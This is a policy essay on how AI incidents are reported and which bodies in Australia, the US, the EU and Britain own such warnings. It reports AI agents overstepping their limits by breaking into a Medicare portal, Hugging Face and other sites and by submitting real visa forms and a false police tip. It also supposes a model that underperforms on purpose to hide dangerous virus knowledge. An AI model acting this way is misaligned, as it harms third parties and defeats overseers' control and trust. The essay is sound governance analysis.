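The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, it broke into the Medicare site. OpenAI later explained that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records or deleted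 anything.

It was still 18 June in the United States, and Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, gave that date in the transcript *Press conference* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026). For the email that followed, he gave the Australian date, 10 September, though it was still the morning of 9 September in California. All dates in the table are Australian.

| Date | What happened | Time since the previous event | Whose delay | Step |
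|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | | | |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the intrusion | Up to 54 days | The sender's, though the receiver missed the intrusion too | Noticing |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | At least 29 days | The sender's | Passing on |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Staff find the email in a daily check | Almost 36 hours | The receiver's | Receiving |
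| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness | 4 days, including a weekend | The receiver's | Assessing |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and the national cyber and AI safety bodies | 4 days | The receiver's | Passing on, within the government |

The prime minister's office learned of the intrusion 92 days after it happened, and 83 of those days had passed before OpenAI sent its email. Services Australia shares responsibility for some of that delay, since it apparently did not notice that the agent had written a file on a government server. A security researcher quoted in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) thought the main lesson was how long both sides had taken to detect the intrusion.

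Services Australia's own delays were shorter. Staff would have found the email on the Thursday if they had checked at the same hour every day, but they did not see it until Friday afternoon. On Monday they began testing whether the weakness was real, and the agency's head of information security told other technology executives about "a potential vulnerability". The agency, which had the means to act, was already repairing and strengthening the site that day, without waiting for a minister or for confirmation of the problem.

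On 15 September Services Australia reported OpenAI's email to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of the country's signals intelligence agency, but the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute heard nothing until 19 September. Those four days mattered because Services Australia could repair its own portal but had no responsibility for anyone else's. OpenAI's models had also been active on sites linked to the Institute of Health and Welfare, the Victorian health department and the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026). When Albanese spoke to the press on 24 September, investigators were still trying to find out which other government systems the incident had affected.

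An OpenAI spokesperson quoted by Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, said the company had notified the organisations. Even if all four received prompt and accurate messages, each would have known only part of what had happened. Someone who could see across state and federal government was needed to recognise that one company's models had been on all four organisations' sites.

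### The wrong inbox?

Albanese objected to the delay and to OpenAI eventually making contact by emailing "just the public mailbox". He said he had raised this with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. When a journalist asked how long the government had taken to retrieve the email, he moved on to the report of 15 September. The answer, almost 36 hours, came out two months later with the documents.

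OpenAI has a partial defence. Services Australia had set up the inbox for the public to report cybersecurity problems, and OpenAI was reporting one. Independent researchers who find a flaw in a website normally write to this kind of address.

But the email reported more than a flaw in the server, which is what the inbox was for. It also said that an AI agent had already used the flaw to get in, without anyone at OpenAI telling it to. That was the first incident of its kind in Australia, and someone with much more authority needed to read about it. OpenAI presented the whole matter as a "security vulnerability", and the staff handled it as one, which put them in roughly the same position as the geology office's clerk who logged the walker's call.

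Sending the email to a better address could have saved at most nine days. If OpenAI had telephoned the National Cyber Security Coordinator on 10 September, the coordinator would have known that day. The month between OpenAI's internal record and its email had another cause. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the company admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, without waiting to complete its investigation.

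To close the hole, Services Australia needed to know only which server to check and roughly what the agent had done there, and the email included both in a few sentences. There was some reason to wait before sending it, because an early report may be wrong and waste a government's time. OpenAI also presumably had other suspicious cases to sort through, since it had found the intrusion during a retrospective review of billions of training and test runs.

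OpenAI had been much quicker to contact Hugging Face in July, but Hugging Face had already announced a break-in. Services Australia did not know that anything had happened. A warning is more useful to an organisation that doesn't know about an incident, but it is also easier to put off because nobody is asking for it.

### Apology and review

OpenAI apologised for the intrusions and for its response to them in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September in the United States (29 September in Australia), and called the episode a new kind of cyber incident. Albanese answered that OpenAI had been constructive and open since the breach became public, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

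On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, conceded to a parliamentary committee in Sydney that the company had mishandled the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). Kwon also promised immediate incident reporting in future, according to Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*. The effect of that promise depends on what event triggers a report. If OpenAI had reported the intrusion as soon as it recorded it, that would have removed the delay of at least 29 days that followed the recording. It would not have removed the delay of up to 54 days before the recording, which only better monitoring of the agents could have shortened.

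The government set up a taskforce under the prime minister's department to urgently review whether existing government processes suited incidents involving AI. The taskforce also included the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Office of AI, the Australian Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. Albanese said the findings would feed into legislation on AI standards that the government plans to introduce in 2027. He also sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the federal police.

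The possible police referral could discourage other companies from reporting incidents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a candid report describes what failed and what engineers knew at the time, so it is as useful to a prosecutor or a plaintiff as to anyone trying to prevent a repeat. OpenAI reported the intrusion itself and then faced a public rebuke, a parliamentary hearing and talk of involving the police. A cautious lawyer at another company might conclude that it is safer to investigate for longer before reporting. But much of the Australian anger was about lateness, so the same lawyer could equally conclude that OpenAI should have written in August.

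### A false tip and twenty visa forms

Anthropic published its own cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Among other things, its models had submitted sensitive forms on real websites and got round restrictions on data. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed in July and September.

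In one case, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a visa application form. The practice page failed to load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete applications. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that it sent one in May and nineteen in August. The State Department had processed none of them when the error came to light, and it said its systems had remained secure.

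The application in May did no harm, but it could have served as a warning because it showed that a broken practice page could send the model to the real one. Anyone who had noticed and understood it would have had about three months to fix the test before the other nineteen applications.

The other case began in July, when a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it. Nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic detected the tip. It then told the police within a couple of weeks at most, compared with at least 29 days for OpenAI in Australia. Both complaints were about late notice, but Anthropic mainly needed to watch its models more closely, while OpenAI also needed a rule about when to tell outsiders.

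The tip was a false alarm, sent to a police channel open to everyone. Press reports said it ended up marked as spam, which was the right result. Any public inbox for warnings collects mistakes and hoaxes, and AI agents can now easily add more. The staff who run such inboxes will probably filter them more strictly, and could then miss a genuine message from a company they have never dealt with.

Anthropic notified each agency concerned and also briefed the White House, which responded by telling developers to disclose incidents immediately. Its public account did not name the agencies, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is reasonable, but it means another agency with a similar online form can't easily tell whether it should worry. The company also stopped the problem by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to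 Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

### Where to send a warning

When a model has entered a government body's website, the company should tell both that body and a national one at once, as Anthropic did, and one of them should be responsible for replying. The body that runs the website can usually fix the vulnerability, but it is badly placed to judge whether the same model has been elsewhere. A national body can judge that, but it may not be able to repair the server.

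A company that wanted to tell the Australian government as a whole could have chosen the cyber security centre, the coordinator or the AI Safety Institute, and might have assumed that whichever it chose would inform the others. The four days after 15 September suggest that it could not have relied on this. Companies would know where to report if there were a single published address for AI incidents, with a telephone number and somebody on duty. This would also let officials confirm that a message really came from the company, which an inbox open to the public does not do.

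These cases are a weak test of how much such an address would matter. The harm was small in all three. The agents had finished by the time the warnings arrived, so no official had to decide within hours whether to shut down a service that people depended on. Leaving an email for 36 hours does little harm when the agent left in June, but it could do a great deal if the agent were still inside, copying itself or changing records.

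These incidents are also known because the companies looked for them and then reported them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to search its own past cybersecurity tests, where it found three more break-ins. A developer that never searched its records would have had nothing to report. An agency in Canberra or Philadelphia could not have distinguished that developer from one that searched and kept quiet, unless the agency noticed the intrusion on its own.

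## Which American institution would own a warning about frontier AI?

In December 2026 an American developer could warn its government about a frontier model by writing to a White House task force, any of three federal agencies or a state emergency office. Each could do something useful with the warning, but none had both a legal duty to receive such warnings and the power to hold back a model. If nobody had yet been hurt, the developer could often legally keep quiet.

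### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump named the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is his administration's preferred term for AI.) Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Scott Kupor; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries among the members.

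On 9 October, when Anthropic published its account of the visa forms and other incidents, the task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately. It called this a national security obligation but did not specify a penalty (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). Its leaders soon added that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated.

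The task force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting, on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Michael's task is to build a system for developers to tell the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). He described his progress at another meeting on 12 November, but the task force had still not adopted a reporting rule (EconoTimes, 2026, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*).

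The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), but it can still put pressure on companies because its members run departments that have legal powers. The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate* reports that Michael has vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against developers that don't cooperate. A developer therefore has good reason to report something, but it is less clear what it must report, or from what point "immediately" is counted. In the Australian case, OpenAI could have counted from the intrusion in June, from its own record of the intrusion in August, or from the end of its investigation.

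The task force has claimed one of the four parts of ownership, a duty to receive warnings, at least about incidents that have already happened. It relies on its members' authority, and its means are uncertain because of the staff cuts at Clayton's own office. It answers to the president, who can dissolve it at any time. Its final report is supposed to determine what the federal government is responsible for, so in December the question of ownership was officially still open.

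The task force lacks an obvious member, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps the operators of power grids, hospitals and other essential services defend their computers. Experts cited in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said the task force could struggle to work with those operators without CISA. In a letter of 17 November released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), senators warned Clayton about several dangers, including decades-old flaws that AI had found in PHP, software used by millions of websites. They asked the task force to convene CISA, other agencies and the developers. The senators evidently thought the task force was the right place to send a warning but could not deal with this one alone.

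### The voluntary federal guidance

The day after the charter meeting, three agencies issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced AI agents. The document came from CISA and two centres, one for security at the National Security Agency (NSA) and one at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards. NIST's centre, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

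The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits on its task or the controls that keep humans in charge. The incident need not affect anyone outside the company. Behaviour caused by an attacker, for example through instructions hidden in a web page, does not count. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

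These definitions would have covered much of what happened in 2026. OpenAI's agents were using the message board by late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and this was at least a near miss and probably a control incident. If the guidance had existed then and OpenAI had followed it, the government might have heard about the agents in time to ask why the tests were continuing.

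But the guidance leaves much of the judgement to developers. It advises them to set their own criteria and severity scores, and lists incident severity scores as a subject for future work. So two companies could follow it in good faith and treat the same event quite differently.

Its last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. None of the three agencies can order a company to withhold a model, but each could use a report. CAISI tests models, so it could judge whether the reported behaviour was likely to recur. The NSA could check whether a foreign government was exploiting the same weakness, and CISA could alert hospitals and power companies. If all three received the report, each might assume that another was following up, as the Houston clinicians may have done with shared alerts.

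CISA will eventually receive some compulsory reports. A 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, but the rule implementing it was still awaiting White House review in November, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Those reports will come mainly from victims. A hospital could report a break-in to its records, but the developer that knew which model was responsible might have no duty to say so.

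NIST has acknowledged that the division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users is unsettled. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announces the findings of a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists clarifying it as future work.

### California, New York and Illinois

State laws have more legal force but apply to fewer events. Under California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, a developer of frontier models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate public authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

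The difficulty is how the law defines an incident. An event counts if someone is killed or injured because somebody stole or tampered with a model's weights, or because a developer lost control of a model. It also counts if a catastrophic risk actually causes harm. The law calls a risk catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

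Only one other kind of event counts, and it requires no harm. A developer must report a model that uses deceptive techniques to get round the developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not apply if the model did so in a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

Californian officials said the attack on Hugging Face fell below the threshold, which is understandable given the definition. OpenAI had lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but nobody was killed or injured, and the known damage was far from catastrophic. The deception clause comes closest to covering the attack, since the agents did get round OpenAI's controls. But officials would have had to decide whether the agents deceived the company, whether the hacking test was designed to provoke such behaviour, and whether the episode showed a higher risk of catastrophe.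 Under this law, a company could leave an attack by about 700 agents unreported, but would have to report a much smaller loss of control if it injured one person.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which apply from 2027, set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The shorter deadline helps only with incidents that meet the legal definition. New York is placing its oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which absorbed the insurance department that had no authority over AIG Financial Products. The new office will have a clearer mandate than that department had.

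These duties might not last. *The Great American AI Act*, a discussion draft from the US House of Representatives, has one section on the "federalization" of state laws that regulate AI model development and another that would protect AI whistleblowers from retaliation. If Congress displaced the state laws before a federal reporting duty took effect, fewer warnings would have a legally required recipient than in December 2026.

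| Body | Duty to receive warnings | Authority to act | Means to act | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | Claimed, but the process is unfinished | None by statute, though its members have powers | Mostly its members' staff | The president |
| CAISSI | Voluntary reports and tests | Cannot block a release | Specialists who test models | The commerce secretary |
| NSA | Voluntary reports and tests | Cannot block a release | Strong technical staff and secret intelligence | The defence secretary and the Director of National Intelligence |
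| CISA | Voluntary reports, with compulsory ones planned | Mostly advice and alerts | Links to operators of essential services | The homeland security secretary |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Compulsory reports of critical safety incidents | Can pass reports on, while the attorney general seeks penalties | Emergency planners, with little experience of testing models | The governor |

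### A hidden ability, found before release

Suppose a Californian developer plans to release a model on 20 December 2026 and has hired an outside evaluator to test it. The model does badly on questions about dangerous viruses. The evaluator then tries another method and discovers that the model has been answering badly on purpose and can give expert help with making such a virus. No one has been harmed when the evaluator tells the developer on 7 December.

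The evaluator's contract required it to tell the developer, but no general law requires it to tell a government. Whether the developer must report the finding to California depends on the deception clause. The developer's lawyers could argue that giving wrong answers does not bypass any control, or that the evaluator designed the test to expose hidden abilities. A state official could reply that safety tests are a form of monitoring, and that a model that fakes its results has defeated them. Both arguments are reasonable. Even if the official is right, the developer has until 22 December to report, which is two days after the release.

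SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks by the time it releases a new frontier model, and to say how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks, and it must follow its own published safety framework. If that framework promises strong safeguards for a model with this ability, releasing the model without them could bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That gives the developer a reason to wait, though the penalty is small compared with the value of a major release.

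The developer may also tell the task force or any of the federal agencies. The federal guidance fits this case better than the Californian definition, because a model that fakes its results in a safety test has produced at least a near miss. The guidance also addresses evaluators, but its practices are voluntary and don't release them from their contracts. California's office accepts reports from the public, so the evaluator could write to it, but would risk being sued by its client. SB 53 protects the developer's employees who work on such risks if they take a serious concern to the state attorney general or a federal authority, but it doesn't give an outside firm the same protection.

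Only the developer has a clear right to stop the release. The evaluator can refuse to endorse the model. Federal testers may already have a copy, because Semafor reports that the government asks developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. But the testers might have run the same kind of test that the model had learned to fail, and they would know about the evaluator's better method only if somebody told them. Even if they knew, they could not block the release.

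The White House might be able to act on a warning. The Brennan Center reports that the administration suddenly locked down access to Anthropic's models, citing vague national security concerns, and argues that developers know they could face legal and financial trouble if they release a model without the government's approval. So the administration has some power to stop a release, but no published rule ties that power to a finding like this one. A president could use it against a harmless model, or fail to use it because the developer never shared the warning.

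### Proposals for a stronger owner

Noam Kolt, Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and their colleagues proposed a broader duty in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), under which developers would share safety-critical information with government, industry and civil society. In the example, the dangerous ability itself would be worth reporting, even if it met no definition of an incident.

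Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, deals with the decision that follows. A developer would promise in advance to have particular safeguards in place if a model gains a particular dangerous ability, and to delay the release if necessary. Nobody would then have to argue about what the evaluator's finding requires. This works less well if the developer alone decides whether the model has gained that ability, or can rewrite the promise on 8 December.

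In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would go further. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These measures would bring outsiders in earlier and give one public body real authority, though over training rather than release.

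Senator Mark Warner would give much of the job to the NSA. His *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026) proposes better tracking of AI security and safety incidents. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), it would also replace voluntary access to models with a mandatory NSA review, backed by penalties. The NSA has the technical skill, but outsiders would find it hard to check how an intelligence agency had handled a warning.

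A rule can make testing compulsory without settling who can stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework that would require CAISSI, under its earlier name, to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISSI could not block deployment, and a developer could go ahead if CAISSI missed a deadline for finishing the evaluation. If CAISSI were understaffed, it would therefore have little effect. In the example, CAISSI might still be reading the evaluator's report on 20 December.

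The most common objection to giving a regulator more power is capture. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Large developers can afford assessments and embedded evaluators more easily than small ones, so they may welcome rules that hold back their competitors. They could also gain influence over their regulator by controlling its access to models and hiring its staff. CAISSI has to advance innovation as well as standards, which resembles the conflict Dennis Thompson found in the regulation of offshore drilling. Separating the two tasks would help with that conflict, and lawmakers could limit small developers' costs by applying the rules only to the most capable models.

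A public body would also need enough staff to assess the reports it received. If five developers each reported ten near misses a week, and one analyst took two days to assess each, the office would need 20 analysts to keep up. Faegre Drinker notes similar doubts about whether a centre that coordinates reports of software flaws could handle the volume that AI produces. Thieves would also know where to look if the reports were gathered on one platform. An office could reduce both problems by asking for short initial notices and leaving technical details with the developer until an analyst needed them.

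### Reports and lawsuits

*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) describes how the Trump administration relies on legal liability to make AI companies take care. This policy gives developers a reason to prevent harm, but it also gives them a reason to keep warnings out of writing, because it adds to the fear that a candid report will end up in court.

The task force seems to have recognised this problem. On 12 November its members discussed how to encourage critical infrastructure operators to describe attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* goes further, reporting that the task force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for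 AI companies that report critical incidents. Such advice would not bind state attorneys general or the families of people harmed by the model.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 limits liability for companies that share signs of cyber threats, or defences against them, in certain ways. It was due to lapse on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extended it. Even if extended, it would probably not cover the evaluator's finding, since a model's hidden knowledge of viruses is not a sign of a cyberattack.

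Aviation handles near misses more leniently. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it has learned. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reported them within ten days, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Pilots have reason to trust NASA because it can't suspend their licences. In an AI version, CAISI could receive reports while another body investigated deliberate wrongdoing. Removing names would protect developers much less, because only about five companies are at the frontier and a description of the model would often identify the sender. Developers would have to rely on legal limits on how the government, and perhaps the courts, could use what they disclosed.

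## Who would own a warning in Europe, in Britain or across borders?

The European Union comes closer than the United States to having an owner for warnings about frontier AI. Its AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to enforce that duty by demanding information, evaluating models, imposing fines and, as a last resort, ordering a model off the European market. The same duties apply to American developers that supply their models in the EU.

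But lawyers disagree about which incidents developers must report, and about whether the Act covers a model that its developer is still testing.

### Two routes for a report

Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. Article 73 requires companies that supply high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or emergency calls, to report serious incidents to national authorities, according to Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*.

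The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, changed this division in July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office now also receives incident reports for systems that a developer builds on its own model. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including systems for policing, border control and the courts. The Omnibus also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. National authorities will therefore probably receive few reports before then.

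| Event | Who should receive a report |
|---|---|
| A serious incident involving one of the most advanced models | The AI Office, and national authorities "as appropriate" |
| A serious incident in a high-risk system that a developer built on its own model | Usually the AI Office |
| A serious incident in a high-risk system built on another company's model | A national authority |
| A dangerous ability that a test reveals before anyone comes to harm | Nobody, under the incident rules |

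Suppose that in 2028 a German company sells Spain an emergency-call system built on an American model. The system ranks a heart attack as minor, and the caller dies. The German company must report the death to a Spanish authority. If the model was at fault, the American developer must report to the AI Office, but the developer may not know that anyone has died. The Spanish authority could treat the death as a local software problem while the same model ranks calls in six other countries.

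A warning can also reach two teams inside the Commission. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, so ChatGPT also falls under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The policy researcher Lena-Maria Böswald sees the main remaining gap as institutional and wants the two enforcement teams to connect their risk assessments, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

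The incident rules would not cover the Californian model that hid its knowledge of viruses, because nobody had been hurt. The AI Office might still learn about the danger in other ways. The European Commission says developers must notify it when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, and must assess and reduce the model's risks. People who work with a developer can also report possible violations confidentially through a whistleblower tool, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An outside evaluator might be able to use the tool, but only to report a suspected breach of the Act, and a dangerous ability is not in itself a breach.

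### Hugging Face and RubyGems

OpenAI reported the July attack on Hugging Face to the AI Office but filed no formal report about RubyGems, an online software registry for programmers. In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit the flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

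OpenAI had also not reported that its agents had turned a German-language website into a message board. Euractiv suggested that the company was interpreting its duty to report narrowly, since the attack on Hugging Face seemed to be the worst of its known incidents. There may have been nothing serious to report about RubyGems if OpenAI's account is right, but if the researchers are right, it was at least a near miss. The RubyGems incident happened about two months before the attack on Hugging Face, and a prompt report could have given the AI Office a reason to ask what else the agents were doing. OpenAI would first have had to notice the incident, though, and it's not clear when it did.

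The AI Office began using its new powers in August. It sent requests for information to more than 30 companies, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Among other things, it asked whether models run in environments they can't break out of, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was looking into OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's break-ins at three organisations. Both companies had voluntarily provided documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. By November, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the office was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

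On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The AI Office had at least asked the companies for more than they first offered, unlike the officials who received BRE's cladding results in 2002. But nearly five months after the attack on Hugging Face, it had not announced a decision.

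### What makes an incident serious?

The text of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
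- serious harm to property or the environment

Fischer and Presta say this arguably excludes the attack on Hugging Face, which had none of these results. They note that the Commission counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents only in non-binding guidance. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

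Under the third item, the answer could depend on what the agent happens to find. EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, so an agent that breaks in and copies a customer list might cause a serious incident, while an agent that gets in by the same method and finds only program files might not. Both break-ins would be equally good evidence that the developer had lost control of its agent. The intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal would probably not have counted as a serious incident even if it had happened in Europe, since OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records.

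A company that is unsure can report anyway. Under the Commission's reporting template, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes reporting less risky. Some risk remains, because OpenAI's report on Hugging Face was followed by months of questions and the prospect of a fine.

### Models that are not yet on the market

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations during tests. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, says the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to testing, and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping. An unnamed Commission official disagreed, saying the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing but can once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face had customers in the EU. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI,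 Anthropic* (2026) quotes both arguments from Euronews, which said the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), finds the same gap in the Act's definitions. The Act defines a "provider" as a company that puts a model on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before release. Together, these definitions suggest that the duty to report starts at release.

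There are three possible ways around this. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The duty to notify the Commission of a model still in development suggests that some obligations begin before release. And the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", though that phrase is an awkward fit for a test that nobody meant to run on a real company.

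Scannell's reading is closer to the Act's wording, but the Commission's is closer to its purpose of protecting people from dangerous models. The case for exempting a model is also weaker once it is on sale, because any further tests come after its release. Only a court can settle the disagreement, and a company fined by the Commission can ask a court to do so. If Scannell is right, the AI Office has no authority over a model during the period when its developer is most likely to switch off its safeguards and ask it to hack.

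The Office is also short of people. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A report by the policy group Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

### Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute has a lot of experience testing frontier models, but it isn't a regulator. Developers give it access voluntarily. It can publish what it finds and warn ministers, but no statute lets it demand access to a model, require a report or stop a release. When models went beyond their permitted targets in its own test in July, it could end the test and tell OpenAI.

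Other British bodies would hear from victims but would not automatically learn which model was responsible. An organisation that loses personal data must normally tell the data protection regulator within 72 hours, and the National Cyber Security Centre helps organisations recover from attacks.

On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will promote during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* from the Prime Minister's Office. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* reports that Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated British AI law.

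The committee could settle an argument between departments over who should respond to a warning. Nobody settled the one between the railway and the county over the slipping hillside. But the committee can only use powers that ministers already have, and a group of ministers can't answer calls around the clock, so somebody else would have to receive the warning and decide that it was serious enough to alert them.

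### A model built in one country and harm in another

Suppose a Californian developer's AI agent escapes from a test, enters the computers of a hospital in Nairobi and leaves a program that would let others in. The hospital doesn't notice. California's law requires no report because nobody has been hurt, and the American federal guidance is voluntary. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply because the incident has no connection with Europe. The developer can choose to tell the hospital, but no treaty on AI requires the American government to tell Kenya's.

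If the hospital were in Lyon, the AI Office might receive a report and pass it to the French authorities. If the AI Office then learned that the same agent had been in Nairobi, it could share confidential details with Kenya only under an agreement to protect those details.

National AI institutes could help pass warnings across borders. In 2024 Britain, the United States, the EU, Kenya and six other members founded an international network of these institutes, which compare methods and run joint tests. An American tester could use those contacts to warn a colleague in Nairobi. But the network has no duty to pass on warnings, and many of its members have no power over developers.

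Each extra handover adds a chance that the warning will be lost. If a warning passes from the developer to its own government, then to the other government and then to the hospital, and each handover works 80% of the time, it arrives only about 51% of the time. If the developer also writes directly to the hospital, with an independent 80% chance of getting through, the figure rises to about 90%. Both routes depend on the developer deciding to warn anyone.

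### Nuclear accidents and epidemics

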